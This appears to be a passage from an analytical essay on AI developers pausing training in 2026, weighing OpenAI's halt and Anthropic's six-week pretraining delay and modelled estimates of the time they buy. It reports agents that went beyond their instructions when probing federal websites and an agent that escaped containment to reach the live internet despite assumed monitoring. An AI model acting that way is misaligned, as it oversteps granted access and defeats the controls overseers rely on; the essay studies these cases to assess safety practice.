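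Early reports suggested a different cause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connected the halt with incidents over the summer, when OpenAI agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. The company had disclosed those incidents only hours before it announced the pause. But IANS quotes OpenAI as attributing the decision to the escape on 20 September, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also treats that escape as separate from the summer incidents.

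This was the clearest case of stopping on evidence of danger, at least for the run in which the agent escaped. Extending the pause to other runs needed a further reason, since OpenAI didn't report that those models had done the same thing. OpenAI explained that it had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the restrictions, which weakened the argument that other runs relying on them were safe. Similarly, an airline might ground the rest of its fleet for inspection after finding a cracked part in one aircraft.

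OpenAI had announced stronger network isolation in August and restarted its large run on 28 August. Twenty-three days later, an agent showed that the company was still relying on a false assumption about internet access. Westover could fairly cite this in the dispute about safety cases, as an example of one that seemed good enough until a model disproved it. But having the assumption in writing helped OpenAI identify what had failed, which other work was affected and what it had to repair. A company that had merely felt confident in its security would have had more trouble working out how far to extend the pause.

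The condition for resuming was unusually specific, since people can check whether a gap is closed. Condon also quotes a looser condition from OpenAI, that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company expected to have to pause again as AI developed. Under both conditions, OpenAI would decide for itself when it had done enough.

### Anthropic's delay

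Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he explains that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. Amodei adds that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision, and that Anthropic acted "proactively".

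If that is right, the evidence ground did not require Anthropic to stop. The delay is best understood as a response to a known shortfall in safeguards, which makes it a case of the rule-out ground rather than a stop because the next model was unpredictable. On its stated reasons, Anthropic would still have waited if it had been able to forecast the model's abilities perfectly but its security and alignment were still below the new standard. If its forecasts had been poor but its safeguards had already met the standard, it would have had no stated reason to wait.

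Unpredictability may still have influenced how high Anthropic set the standard. As the earlier calculation about safeguards showed, a developer whose forecast covers a wide range should prepare for the upper end of it. But the announcement doesn't mention this, and Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued instead that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. That concern would apply even if developers had predicted the rapid progress accurately, since they could still be unprepared for it.

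Anthropic also had reasons to know about the shortfall, though Amodei denies that an incident caused the delay. Westover cites reports from October that security researchers had got into Anthropic's systems. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report appeared the same month. In August, according to Axios, Anthropic had maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That claim is compatible with the later delay, because safeguards that are adequate for current models may be too weak for the next one. But anyone who took the claim as general reassurance would have reason to reconsider.

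Anthropic's position assigns the burden of proof differently for two decisions. Anthropic waits to start its next training run until its safeguards meet a standard, but it continues building AI unless it comes to believe that safe development is impossible. The stricter rule therefore applies to the smaller decision, which Anthropic would also lose less by postponing.

The delay's weakest feature is its condition for resuming. Amodei announced a minimum length and two aims, but no test for whether Anthropic had achieved them. "At least six weeks" allows for a longer delay if security is still too weak in January, but outsiders can't tell whether one is needed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had criticised earlier slowdowns on similar grounds, telling Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

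Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have finished pre-training some models and moved on to post-training them, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a deception in such a public statement. RogerDearnaley pointed to other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. The evaluators that Anthropic has begun to embed in the company could resolve some of these doubts if they are free to report how it used its computers during the six weeks.

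### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project modelled how far Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities. Lifland reports that the group's median estimate was only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay, though the group thinks this is slightly too low.

The figure is probably so low mainly because Anthropic delayed one stage of training and did not stop its research. Staff can keep looking for better methods and use the spare computing power for experiments or post-training existing models.

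Anthropic announced another measure at the same time, which Lotz describes as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. The AI Futures Project expects this to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up while AI increasingly speeds up its own development, because the wait would apply again to each new model. The median estimates for waiting periods are:

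| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei proposes the longer period for legislation, and the estimate assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls that assumption generous and stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain. They also come from a group that wants a much longer pause, but the comparison between the measures depends more on whether AI will do most of the research than on the group's position.

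Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the estimate of two to three days, since a delay can erase much of one company's lead and still do little to slow the arrival of dangerous abilities.

The estimate also doesn't measure what Anthropic said the delay was for. If the six weeks of work cut the chance that someone steals the next model's weights from 10 to 5 per cent, that could be worth far more than a few days of extra time, even if dangerous capabilities arrived exactly on schedule. If the work barely improves security or alignment, the world gains only two or three days.
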